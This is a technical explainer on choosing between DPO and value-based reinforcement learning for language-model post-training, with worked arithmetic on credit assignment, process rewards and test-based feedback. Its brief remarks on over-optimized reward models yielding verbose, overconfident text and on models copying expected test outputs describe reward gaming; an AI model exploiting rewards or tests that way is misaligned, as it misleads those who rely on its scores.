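# Choosing between DPO and value-based training by how fine-grained the reward is

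## Background: one decision per answer, or one per step

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model is fluent but tends to continue a question with whatever might follow it on a web page. Further training, called post-training, teaches it to answer. Some of this is imitation of good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, where the model gets a score for what it wrote instead of an answer to copy. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop, which is to sample responses to a prompt, score each for quality, and adjust the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

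In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people will pick as better. RLHF became a standard tool of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because people can express a preference more easily than they can write it down as a rule. For math and code, the scores can often come from a program that checks the result directly.

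The example throughout is this problem. A box holds 12 pens. Maria buys 3 boxes and gives away 8 pens. How many are left? The correct answer is 28. Suppose the model writes "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 8 = 30". Its only mistake is in the multiplication, but a checker that looks only at the final number gives the whole solution a 0.

### Two descriptions of the same model

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target.

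A language model fits this vocabulary in two ways. In the token-level decision process, a kind of Markov decision process (MDP), the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the answer:

$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

The last equation is the transition, which only appends the token. After "3 × 12 =" the action "38" leads to the state "3 × 12 = 38" with certainty, whereas the room's response to the thermostat is uncertain. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the usual reward for this process: zero at every token until the model emits its end-of-sequence marker, then the score of the finished answer. This setup normally omits discounting, the common practice of counting later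 rewards for less. Lambert argues that because the score belongs to the completed answer, there is no principled reason to shrink the early tokens' share of it.

The other description is the contextual bandit. "Bandit" is old slang for a slot machine, and in a bandit problem a player chooses which of several machines to play. In a contextual bandit, the player also sees a situation before choosing. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of online advertising, where the web page is the context, the choice of ad is the action, and a click is the reward. The choice has no influence on which page comes next. For a language model, the prompt is the context and the entire answer is one action, or "arm". In the pens problem, "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 8 = 30" is a single arm, and it received no reward. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different answers of twenty tokens,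 but the model never has to list them because it builds its answer token by token.

Practitioners have mixed these two approaches for years. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out a contradiction in classical RLHF. The reward model scores the whole response as one decision, as in a bandit problem, while the optimizer that uses those scores works on values token by token. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a loss that trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, avoids this contradiction because its original derivation uses the bandit formulation throughout.

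### The shared objective

Both descriptions serve the same goal. Write $\pi$ for the policy, the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, a frozen earlier copy of it. Training tries to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's answers, and the second is a penalty for drifting from the reference. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference.

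The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference. If the reference gave an answer a probability of 0.02 and the policy now gives it 0.5, the log-ratio is about 3.2. With a reward of 1 for that answer, the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.32, well below the reward, but at $\beta = 0.5$ it is 1.6, which exceeds the reward.

Training penalizes drift because a learned reward model only approximates what people want. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models via On-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the penalty as keeping the policy out of regions where the reward model is unreliable. In those regions, according to Lambert, the reward keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines, and the text typically becomes verbose and overconfident. A program that checks whether the answer is 28 is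 much harder to exploit, and work on reasoning often drops the penalty. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025), for instance, sets $\beta$ to zero.

The objective also has a token-by-token form. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio for the answer is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, accordingly write

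$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Big( r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \Big)\Big]$$

If the only reward arrives at the last token, the two formulas give the same number. The bandit and the token-level process then have the same goal and differ in how training determines what to change.

### Value, advantage and credit

The value $V(s)$ of a partial answer $s$ is the expected reward if the model continues from there. If the reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, and we ignore the $\beta$ penalty, the value is the probability that the final result is correct. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the model adds the token $a$ next and then continues. The advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ measures how much better that token is than the model's average choice at that point.

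As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model always starts the pens problem with "3 × 12 =", then writes "36" with probability 0.8 and "38" with probability 0.2. After "36" it succeeds 95% of the time. After "38" it succeeds only in the 5% of cases where it corrects the error. Then $Q$ is 0.95 for "36" and 0.05 for "38", and the value of the state "3 × 12 =" is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. The advantage of "36" is +0.18 and that of "38" is −0.72.

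Since the transition only appends the token, there is a convenient shortcut. The action value equals the immediate reward plus the value of the longer text, $Q(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1})$. (Some methods fold the $\beta$ penalty into the values, and the relation then becomes the soft Bellman equation.) The advantage of a token in mid-answer is thus just the change in the chance of success when the model writes it. Here is the failed solution, piece by piece:

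| Text written | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Credit per token if the whole answer is one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 12 =" | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| "38" | 0.77 | 0.05 | −0.72 | −0.77 |
| "38 − 8 =" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.77 |
| "30", end | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.77 |

The last column shows the bandit calculation. The answer scored 0 and the average answer to this prompt scores 0.77, so every token receives −0.77. The advantages also add up to −0.77, but nearly all of that total comes from "38". The usual update raises the probability of tokens with positive credit and lowers it for tokens with negative credit. On this sample, giving every token the same credit therefore discourages a good opening and a correct subtraction as strongly as the mistake.

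The credit assignment problem is working out which parts of an answer caused its success or failure. In the pens problem, this means finding "38". *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, treats credit assignment as the shared bottleneck of training on sparse final rewards.

Flat credit is more reasonable than the table suggests. The opening "3 × 12 =" also appears in every correct solution, where it gets +0.23, and over many fresh samples the upward and downward pushes cancel out, leaving only noise. Lambert lists the whole-answer reward and the advantage as alternative weights in the same update, and notes that the advantage has the lowest variance in theory if training can compute it accurately. The trainer isn't given values like the 0.77 and 0.05 above, so it has to estimate them.

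Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that much supposedly token-level training is effectively a bandit problem. They attribute this to two assumptions: that the state is just the list of past actions, and that training spreads the final reward evenly over all tokens. Their main target is GRPO, a popular method that compares several answers to the same prompt and assigns each answer a single credit value. They are right about the even split, but the other assumption seems to matter less, since the states in the table are also just past tokens and still have very different values. Treating each token as an action makes no difference unless some estimate distinguishes between positions.

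### Learning the values

Such an estimate usually comes from a critic, a network that predicts the value of a partial answer. The critic can learn from the final score once an answer is complete. Suppose its estimate for "3 × 12 =" is 0.77, and each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the new evidence. The failed solution's final score of 0 then lowers the estimate to 0.693.

The critic can also learn by bootstrapping, which updates its estimate toward its own rating of the text one token later, before the model has written anything further. If it already rates "3 × 12 = 38" at 0.05, the estimate for "3 × 12 =" moves toward 0.05 and lands at 0.698. Bootstrapping keeps random variation in the rest of the answer from affecting the update, but it also passes on the critic's mistakes. Had the critic wrongly rated "3 × 12 = 38" at 0.6, the estimate would have dropped only to 0.753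 despite the arithmetic error. Ji and colleagues report that one-step bootstrapping is heavily biased and performs poorly when the value function starts from a bad initialization.

The source of the answers also matters. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, such as a file of a thousand solutions to the pens problem. Online training has the current model write new solutions as it goes, perhaps eight per round, and scores those. Ji and colleagues criticize online methods because this sampling is compute-intensive and unstable. Offline training avoids the extra compute, but the cancellation that makes flat credit work then depends on which solutions are in the file.

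Online training has a different limit because it can only reinforce what the model produces. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for reproducing a particular movie quote, with no partial credit. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing the quote learned to do so after a plateau of 40 training steps, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. The two models also differed in size, but the pattern held when the researchers raised or lowered the starting probability by fine-tuning beforehand. They found that training with a denser reward could teach behavior that the starting model almost never showed.

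### Where the choice arises

How credit is assigned matters little for two lines of arithmetic. Zhang calls flat credit, which gives every step the same reward or penalty, crude but workable for shorter answers. Zhang puts solutions to easy math problems at around 500 tokens and solutions to hard competition problems at 10,000 to more than 30,000. Agents, models that work through many turns with tools such as a browser or a code runner, routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. If an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3, flat credit penalizes the dozens of correct actions that follow as much as the mistake.

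At that length, a single token is often too small a unit to reason about. The action can instead be a segment (a stretch of text longer than a token but shorter than a full answer) or an entire turn. With turns, the model's action no longer fully determines the next state, because the model doesn't control what the browser or code runner returns. The definitions of value and advantage still apply, with averages taken over the possible replies.

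The choice also matters when the feedback scores each step separately. Suppose a grader marks the pens solution this way. The attempt "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 8 = 30" gets 0 for the first step and 1 for the second, while "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 8 = 26" gets 1 and then 0. If we treat each answer as one action, both get a total of 1, and we lose the information about which step was wrong. Ji and colleagues make this objection to bandit methods in general, because these methods add up the process rewards and lose their positions.

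This report uses "value-based training" for the alternative to treating the answer as one action. The term covers any method that learns a value for partial responses and uses it to train the policy, including PPO and other actor-critic methods. Textbooks often reserve it for methods that learn a value function and choose actions from it, and *Reinforcement Learning* classifies PPO, the best-known online method with a critic, as policy-based.

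A practitioner has to decide whether it is worth learning those values to estimate what each part of an answer contributed, or whether to train on whole answers with DPO. The feedback may be one preference per answer, a check on the final result, scores for individual steps, or the output of a test suite. How fine-grained it is does not settle the choice alone, since every advantage in the table above came from a single score at the end.

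## First step: establish what the feedback says and when it arrives

Two teams can both describe their data as step-level rewards and have very different things. One may have people marking each line of a solution right or wrong, while the other has a program estimating how often the model still succeeds from that line. Four questions separate such cases:

1. Is the feedback a comparison between responses, or a score for one response?
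2. At which points of the response does it arrive?
3. Is it a true reward for what the model wrote, or an estimate of later success?
4. Can the model restart from the middle of a response to gather more feedback?

A person who prefers one chat reply to another hasn't graded either of them. The usual model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes each reply has a hidden reward $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

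$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 2 and 1 give 73%, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. Someone who compares two solutions to the pens problem, one ending in 30 and the other in 26, may well prefer one of them. The resulting label doesn't record that both are wrong, whereas a final-answer check gives both a 0.

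Scores are easy to convert into comparisons, for instance by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. Converting comparisons into scores requires a reward model, and even a perfect one recovers the rewards for a prompt only up to an additive constant.

### Where the feedback arrives

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) defines the two standard cases for a response of $H$ steps. Process data contain a reward $r_h$ for every step, while outcome data contain the same steps but only the total reward, $R = r_1 + \dots + r_H$. The paper treats preferences between whole responses as an extension of the outcome case, since a preference also arrives only once the responses are complete.

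Human step labels often stop partway through a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark the steps of math solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and used the labels only up to the first wrong step. In "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 8 = 30", the multiplication would get a negative label and the subtraction none. If a reliable verdict on the whole solution is already available, such labels add only the position of the first mistake in wrong solutions.

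Math solutions divide naturally into lines, but in ordinary prose a full stop may have little to do with where the quality changes. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, cut the text wherever a learned token-by-token reward changes sharply. They avoid training on the token rewards directly because these are noisy, and they write the trade-off as a total error:

$$\text{err} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t \in S_k}(r_t - r_k)^2 + c^2K$$

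$K$ is the number of segments, $S_k$ the set of tokens in segment $k$, $r_t$ a token's true reward, $r_k$ the segment's reward, and $c$ the noise in each score. Suppose an answer has four tokens worth +1 followed by four worth −1, and $c^2$ is 0.5. A single score for the whole answer has an error of 8.5, and eight token scores have an error of 4. Two segment scores have an error of 1 if the boundary falls exactly where the reward changes, but 6.3 if it falls two tokens too early, which is worse than scoring every token. The formula assumes that scores are equally noisy for segments of any length, which may not hold for a real reward model.

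### Rewards and forecasts

A good score on a step can mean that the step is correct, or that the model will probably reach the right answer from there. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) stress the difference between process reward models, which judge the current step, and value models, which predict eventual success. Monte Carlo scores are predictions of eventual success. A model completes the solution several times from a given point, and the score is the share of completions that end correctly.

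Zhang and colleagues sampled eight completions per step and, in one version, labeled the step correct if any of them succeeded. In the invented pens example, the model recovers from "3 × 12 = 38" 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight completions reaches 28 is $1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$, so this rule would label the false multiplication correct about a third of the time. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If a correct step leads to success only 5% of the time, all eight completions fail about two times out of three, and the step is labeled incorrect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels were worse at finding the first wrong step than a model trained on far fewer human labels.

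The 5% for "38" is exactly right as a forecast, but it is misleading if read as a judgment of whether the step is correct. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) separates the forecast from the judgment by training on one label for value and another for correctness.

Adding up forecasts as if they were rewards also rewards repetition. After "3 × 12 = 36" the chance of success is 0.95, and a model that restated this line five times would collect 0.95 each time without progress. Using advantages as rewards avoids this, because the advantage of each restatement would be about zero. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards, whereas action values can lead to a suboptimal policy.

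A true reward covers only what it checks, so a final-answer check passes the solution "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 8 = 28", which contains two errors that cancel. Lightman and colleagues note that such false positives are a weakness of grading by the final answer.

### Restarting from the middle

A partial answer is only text, so a language model can continue from any point in it. *VinePPO* (2024) estimates the value of a partial answer without a critic, by sampling continuations and averaging their final rewards. The estimate is unbiased but noisy. With eight continuations from "3 × 12 =", where the true value is 0.77, the typical error is about 0.15.

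A restart produces new feedback only if something can score the new ending. A program can check a thousand new answers to the pens problem, but a dataset of human preferences covers only the replies already in it, so scoring new ones requires more human labeling or a reward model.

Agents are harder to restart because their actions can change the external environment. Zhang's survey of credit assignment distinguishes feeding the text back into the model, resuming the exact internal state of generation, and restoring the external environment. An agent that deleted a file at turn 5 can't return to turn 4 by rereading the transcript. In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) restored intermediate states for agents in text-based games and a simulated web shop, and sampled four continuations from each of two such states. Their method, FACTOR, needed 3.5 times as many environment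 interactions and 1.25 times the running time of the method it builds on.

When restoring isn't possible, a log may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang constructs a case in which an agent acts exactly when some hidden condition holds, and every run succeeds. The log has no run in which the agent did otherwise under the same condition, so the action could have been either helpful or harmful.

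### Eight common signals

The table applies the four questions to eight kinds of feedback. A prefix is the part of a response written so far.

| Signal | Comparison or score | Where it arrives | Reward or forecast | Restart to gather more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference between two chat replies | Comparison | After both replies | Direct judgment of the replies | Only with new labels or a reward model |
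| Final-answer check | Score, two levels | End of the response | True reward for the result, blind to the reasoning | Yes, cheaply |
| Human label on each reasoning step | Score, often three levels | After each step, often only up to the first mistake | Direct judgment of the step | Only with new labels |
| Monte Carlo score for a prefix | Score from 0 to 1 | End of the prefix | Forecast of later success | Yes, restarts produce the score |
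| Learned segment score | Score, continuous | After each segment | A model's approximation of a judgment | Yes, the same model can score new text |
| One pass/fail over all tests | Score, two levels | After the finished program | True reward, as far as the tests reach | Yes, by running the tests again |
| Fraction of tests passed | Score, many levels | After the finished program | True reward for partial success | Yes, by running the tests again |
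| Test output between turns of a coding agent | Text, convertible to a score | After each attempt | True result for that attempt | Yes, if files and tools can return to their earlier state |

### A finer scale is not a finer position

The fraction of tests passed gives more detail than a single pass or fail, but only about the program as a whole. Suppose a model writes a two-line program for problems like Maria's. The first line adds the number of boxes to the number of pens per box, where it should multiply, and the second subtracts the pens given away. The program passes a test with 2 boxes of 2 pens, because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. It also passes a test where every number is zero. It fails a test with 3 boxes of 12 pens and 8 given away, returning 7 instead of 28. The fraction, 2/3, distinguishes this program from one that fails all three tests, which a pass/fail reward can't do, but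 neither reward shows that the first line is wrong.

*RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a method for training code models on test results, refines the scale and the position of the feedback separately. One of its rewards is −0.3 + 1.3 × the fraction of tests passed, so the program above would get 0.57 for every token. Another part of the feedback is a fixed penalty of −0.3, but for most crashes it applies only to the tokens of the line where the program crashed.

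For many failures, the feedback doesn't identify a specific line. Liu and colleagues penalize the entire program for timeouts and runaway recursion, and a program that runs normally but wrongly returns 7 produces no error message. Even a crash can identify the wrong line, since line 9 may divide by a zero that line 3 computed incorrectly.

Test output between turns has a position in the conversation, after one attempt and before the next. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gave a model up to three attempts at each competitive programming problem. After a failed attempt, the conversation included the results of a public set of tests. The reward, given at the end, was 1 if the final program passed every public and private test and −1 otherwise. The test output shows which attempt failed, but not necessarily which line caused the failure.

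In this setup, the task reward comes only at the end, apart from a penalty of 0.2 for a response without valid code. The output between turns isn't a reward, and turning each public test result into one would be a separate decision. Gehring and colleagues kept the private tests hidden partly so that the model couldn't succeed by copying expected outputs from the feedback.

### Units of reward, credit and update

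Rewards, credit assignment and policy updates may each use a different unit of text. PPO and GRPO train on responses from a slightly older copy of the policy, so they compute the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the sampled text. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range. The ratio can be computed for each token or for the whole response.

| Method | Unit of reward | Unit of credit | Unit of the update ratio |
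|---|---|---|---|
| Classical RLHF with PPO | Response | Token | Token |
| GRPO | Response | Response | Token |
| GSPO | Response | Response | Response |
| RLEF | Mostly the whole conversation | Turn | Token |
| FACTOR | Whole run | Action, then token | Token |

Classical RLHF combines one reward per response with token-level values. RLEF learns one value per turn and gives all tokens in that turn the same advantage. Gehring and colleagues report that, in early experiments, combining a token-level policy with turn-level values worked better than using either tokens or turns for both.

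Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward. A probability ratio corrects for the older policy only on average over many samples, and GRPO has one sample at each token position, so they consider its token ratios mostly noise. Their method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios over the response, which is 1.044 for four tokens with ratios 1.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. This is above their GSPO upper limit of 1.0004, so a response with positive credit would drop out of the update completely. Under their GRPO limit of 1.27, all four tokens would stay in.

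In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GSPO trained more efficiently even though it clipped far more tokens. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) suggests that the benefit comes from clipping whole responses and that the response-level weights may be unnecessary. Experiments on a similar model offer preliminary support for this. The matching principle doesn't require uniform credit. Zheng and colleagues also offer a variant for multi-turn training that keeps the response-level ratio but lets each token have its own advantage.

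FACTOR first assigns credit to each action, then distributes it among the action's tokens. Averaging over all tokens at once would make a six-token action count twice as much as a three-token action with the same credit, so Ma and colleagues average within each action first. Removing the separate action credits lowered success by 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points on their three benchmarks. Removing the token allocation lowered it by 1.6 and 2.1 points on two of them and made almost no difference on the third. Most of the gain therefore came from distinguishing between actions, even though each run had only one final outcome.

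Conversely, adding detailed rewards together loses the record of which turn earned each one. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to search Wikipedia in one turn and answer a trivia question in the next. They compared a reward for the final answer alone, a sum of the search and answer rewards, and the same two rewards kept separate by turn. The sum gives both turns the same credit. With separate rewards, the search gets credit for its own result and for the answer that follows, while the answer gets credit only for itself.

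The share of exactly correct answers was 0 with the final reward alone, 0.33 with the sum and 0.50 with separate rewards. The agent trained on the final reward alone had stopped making successful searches. Comparing the sum with separate rewards is more informative, because both versions had the same reward information. However, the separate version also normalized each reward on its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

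Merging step scores into one does no harm when the task is only to rank finished answers. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities and use the product to pick the best of many solutions.

### What each signal leaves open

- For a human preference between replies, are the existing pairs close enough to what the model now writes, and can anyone judge new replies during training?
- With a final-answer check, are the solutions long enough to justify estimating values inside them, and how often does flawed reasoning pass?
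- If people label each reasoning step, what should training do with the unlabeled text after the first mistake?
- Which model produced the completions behind a Monte Carlo score, and does the forecast still hold once the policy has changed?
- Does a learned segment score remain accurate on the new kinds of text that training encourages, and do the boundaries fall where the quality changes?
- When the only signal is one pass/fail over all tests, how often does the starting model pass?
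- Does a higher fraction of tests passed mean that a program is closer to correct, or can it come from handling only the easy cases?
- Should test output between turns remain something the model reads, or should it also become a reward?

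## When one preference per answer is enough: DPO

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant for a short message declining a wedding invitation. The assistant writes two drafts, and a reader prefers the first. No program can score either draft, so the reader's choice is the only feedback. DPO can learn from such choices without a separate reward model or critic, and in its standard offline form, the policy generates no new responses during training.

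### From a preference to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from the Bradley–Terry model and the KL-penalized objective $J$. Call the preferred answer $y_w$ (the winner) and the other $y_l$ (the loser). With the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

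Classical RLHF searches for a policy that maximizes $J$ by reinforcement learning, but for any given reward the best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalizer $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, rewrite the objective for a single prompt as

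$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when the divergence is zero, which means $\pi = \pi^*$. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two drafts with rewards 1 and 0, the best policy produces the better draft 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 99.99% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

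Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every possible answer. DPO avoids it by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The preference formula contains only the difference between the two rewards, and both answers have the same prompt, so the two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and taking the negative log-probability of the reader's choice gives the DPO loss:

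$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Computing the margin $m$ takes four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each model. The reference model never changes, so Lambert suggests computing its two values before training, which halves peak memory. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the drift penalty enters through the reference model, so the loss has no separate term for it.

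If training with $\beta = 0.1$ produces log-ratios of +2 for the winner and −3 for the loser, the policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to generate the winner and about a twentieth as likely to generate the loser. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, so the modeled chance that a reader prefers the winner is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. Before training, when the policy equals the reference, the margin is 0, the modeled chance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

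### One weight for every token

Written out token by token, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

where $y_{w,<t}$ is the part of the winner before token $t$. The factor in front belongs to the pair as a whole. In the example it is 0.1 × σ(−0.5) = 0.038, so every token of the winner gets a weight of +0.038 and every token of the loser −0.038. If the policy had ranked the pair wrongly, with a margin of −0.5, the weight would be 0.062. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

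In DPO, the gradient on each token depends mainly on how unlikely the token was. Raising a token's log-probability pushes its raw score up in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is its current probability. The score of a token at 99% therefore barely moves, while that of a token at 20% moves a lot, whether or not the reader cared about either. This differs from Lambert's account, in which each token's gradient depends on how much it contributed to the preference margin, which lets the optimizer find the tokens that matter.

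When two answers share an opening, their DPO gradients cancel exactly over it, because the model chose the same tokens from the same state. If we pair the pens solution "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 8 = 28" with the failed "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 8 = 30", the first tokens that contribute to training are "36" and "38". DPO then gives the failed solution's correct subtraction the same negative weight as its mistake.

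### The same loss, token by token

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues reach the same loss from the token-level decision process. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a partial answer under the best possible policy, counting future rewards minus future drift penalties. For that policy, the soft Bellman equation can be written as

$$r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t) = \beta\big[\log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

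The left-hand side is the advantage of the token. When we add up the equation along an answer, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the last token is zero, so only the starting value is left:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The starting state $s_0$ is the prompt. Two answers to one prompt share $V^*(s_0)$, so it cancels just as $Z(x)$ did.

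The pens problem can illustrate the best policy's log-ratios. If the reference policy has the invented probabilities from earlier, a correct result has a reward of 1, and $\beta = 0.5$, the state "3 × 12 =" has a soft value of 0.89.

| Text written | Soft value before | Soft value after, or final reward | β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "36" | 0.89 | 0.98 | +0.09 |
| the rest, ending in 28 | 0.98 | reward 1 | +0.02 |
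| "38" | 0.89 | 0.14 | −0.75 |
| the rest, ending in 30 | 0.14 | reward 0 | −0.14 |

The correct solution totals +0.11 and the failed one −0.89. They differ by exactly 1, which matches their difference in reward, and most of that gap comes from "38". A policy that reached this optimum would contain token-level credit, even though no one had scored individual tokens.

More generally, Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any token-level reward up to shaping, which moves reward around within an answer by adding $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ at each token, for some function $\Phi$ of the state. For example, giving a reward of 1 for writing "36" differs only by shaping from giving it at the end of every solution that contains this "36", and both lead to the same best policy.

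The proof covers what the model can represent, but training may still assign credit to the wrong tokens. The loss on the pens pair depends only on the totals, so moving the −0.75 from "38" to the minus sign after it would leave the loss unchanged. Only other pairs, such as those with solutions that contain "38" and then recover, and the network's generalization from similar problems can separate the two explanations.

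The empirical evidence in *From r to Q* is thin. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then inserted two errors into a correct summary about a salary negotiation, changing an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level job to a management position. The log-ratios changed at the altered words and stayed mostly the same elsewhere. The example is encouraging but qualitative, and the researchers themselves call for a large-scale study.

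### When whole-answer preferences suffice

Five conditions make DPO a sufficient choice, and the wedding message meets all of them.

$Z(x)$ cancels because both drafts answer the same request, so it generally won't cancel for ratings collected from separate conversations. Suppose one user approves a correct solution to the pens problem and another approves a correct solution to a much harder problem, whose starting value is only 0.10. Under the best policy, the scaled log-ratios add up to 0.11 for the first solution and 0.90 for the second. If we treated the two solutions as a pair, the DPO formula would give the pens solution a 31% chance of being preferred, although both earned the same reward.

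The reader also judges the message as a whole, since a rude last line ruins a warm opening. If a reader prefers a long research report with better sources to one with a clearer conclusion, DPO lowers the probability of the clear conclusion too. Training on many pairs can average this out if readers want roughly the same things. When they don't, a single hidden reward can't fit them all. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked DPO training on conflicting preferences and found that margins grew for pairs reflecting the majority view but stayed negative and kept falling for minority pairs.

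Nothing outside the model intervenes while it writes the message, but an agent's results also depend on its environment. Suppose an agent searches for train tickets, and the value of its position afterward is 0.9 if the website works and 0.1 if it returns an error, each with probability one half. Two runs can make the same search and end up 0.8 apart by luck. The starting value still cancels, but this difference doesn't, so DPO treats it as a difference between the model's choices. Developers still use DPO for agents. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continued training of large models, includes a DPO stage on synthetic research tasks, followed by reinforcement learning.

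The pairs also have to cover what the model will write. When the current model writes both drafts, the reader judges the kind of message it produces, but pairs from an older model that wrote three plain sentences reveal little about a new model's habit of adding headings and bullet points. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, point out that learning the best policy from a fixed dataset would in theory require even coverage of all prompts and responses, which no real dataset has.

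Finally, a tactful refusal has no reliable score, whereas the pens problem does. Turning that score into pairs throws information away. If the model fails or succeeds on all eight attempts, there is no correct–incorrect pair to train on. If the results are mixed, the pairs don't record the success rate. DPO may still help on tasks with a reliable score, but it doesn't use all the available feedback.

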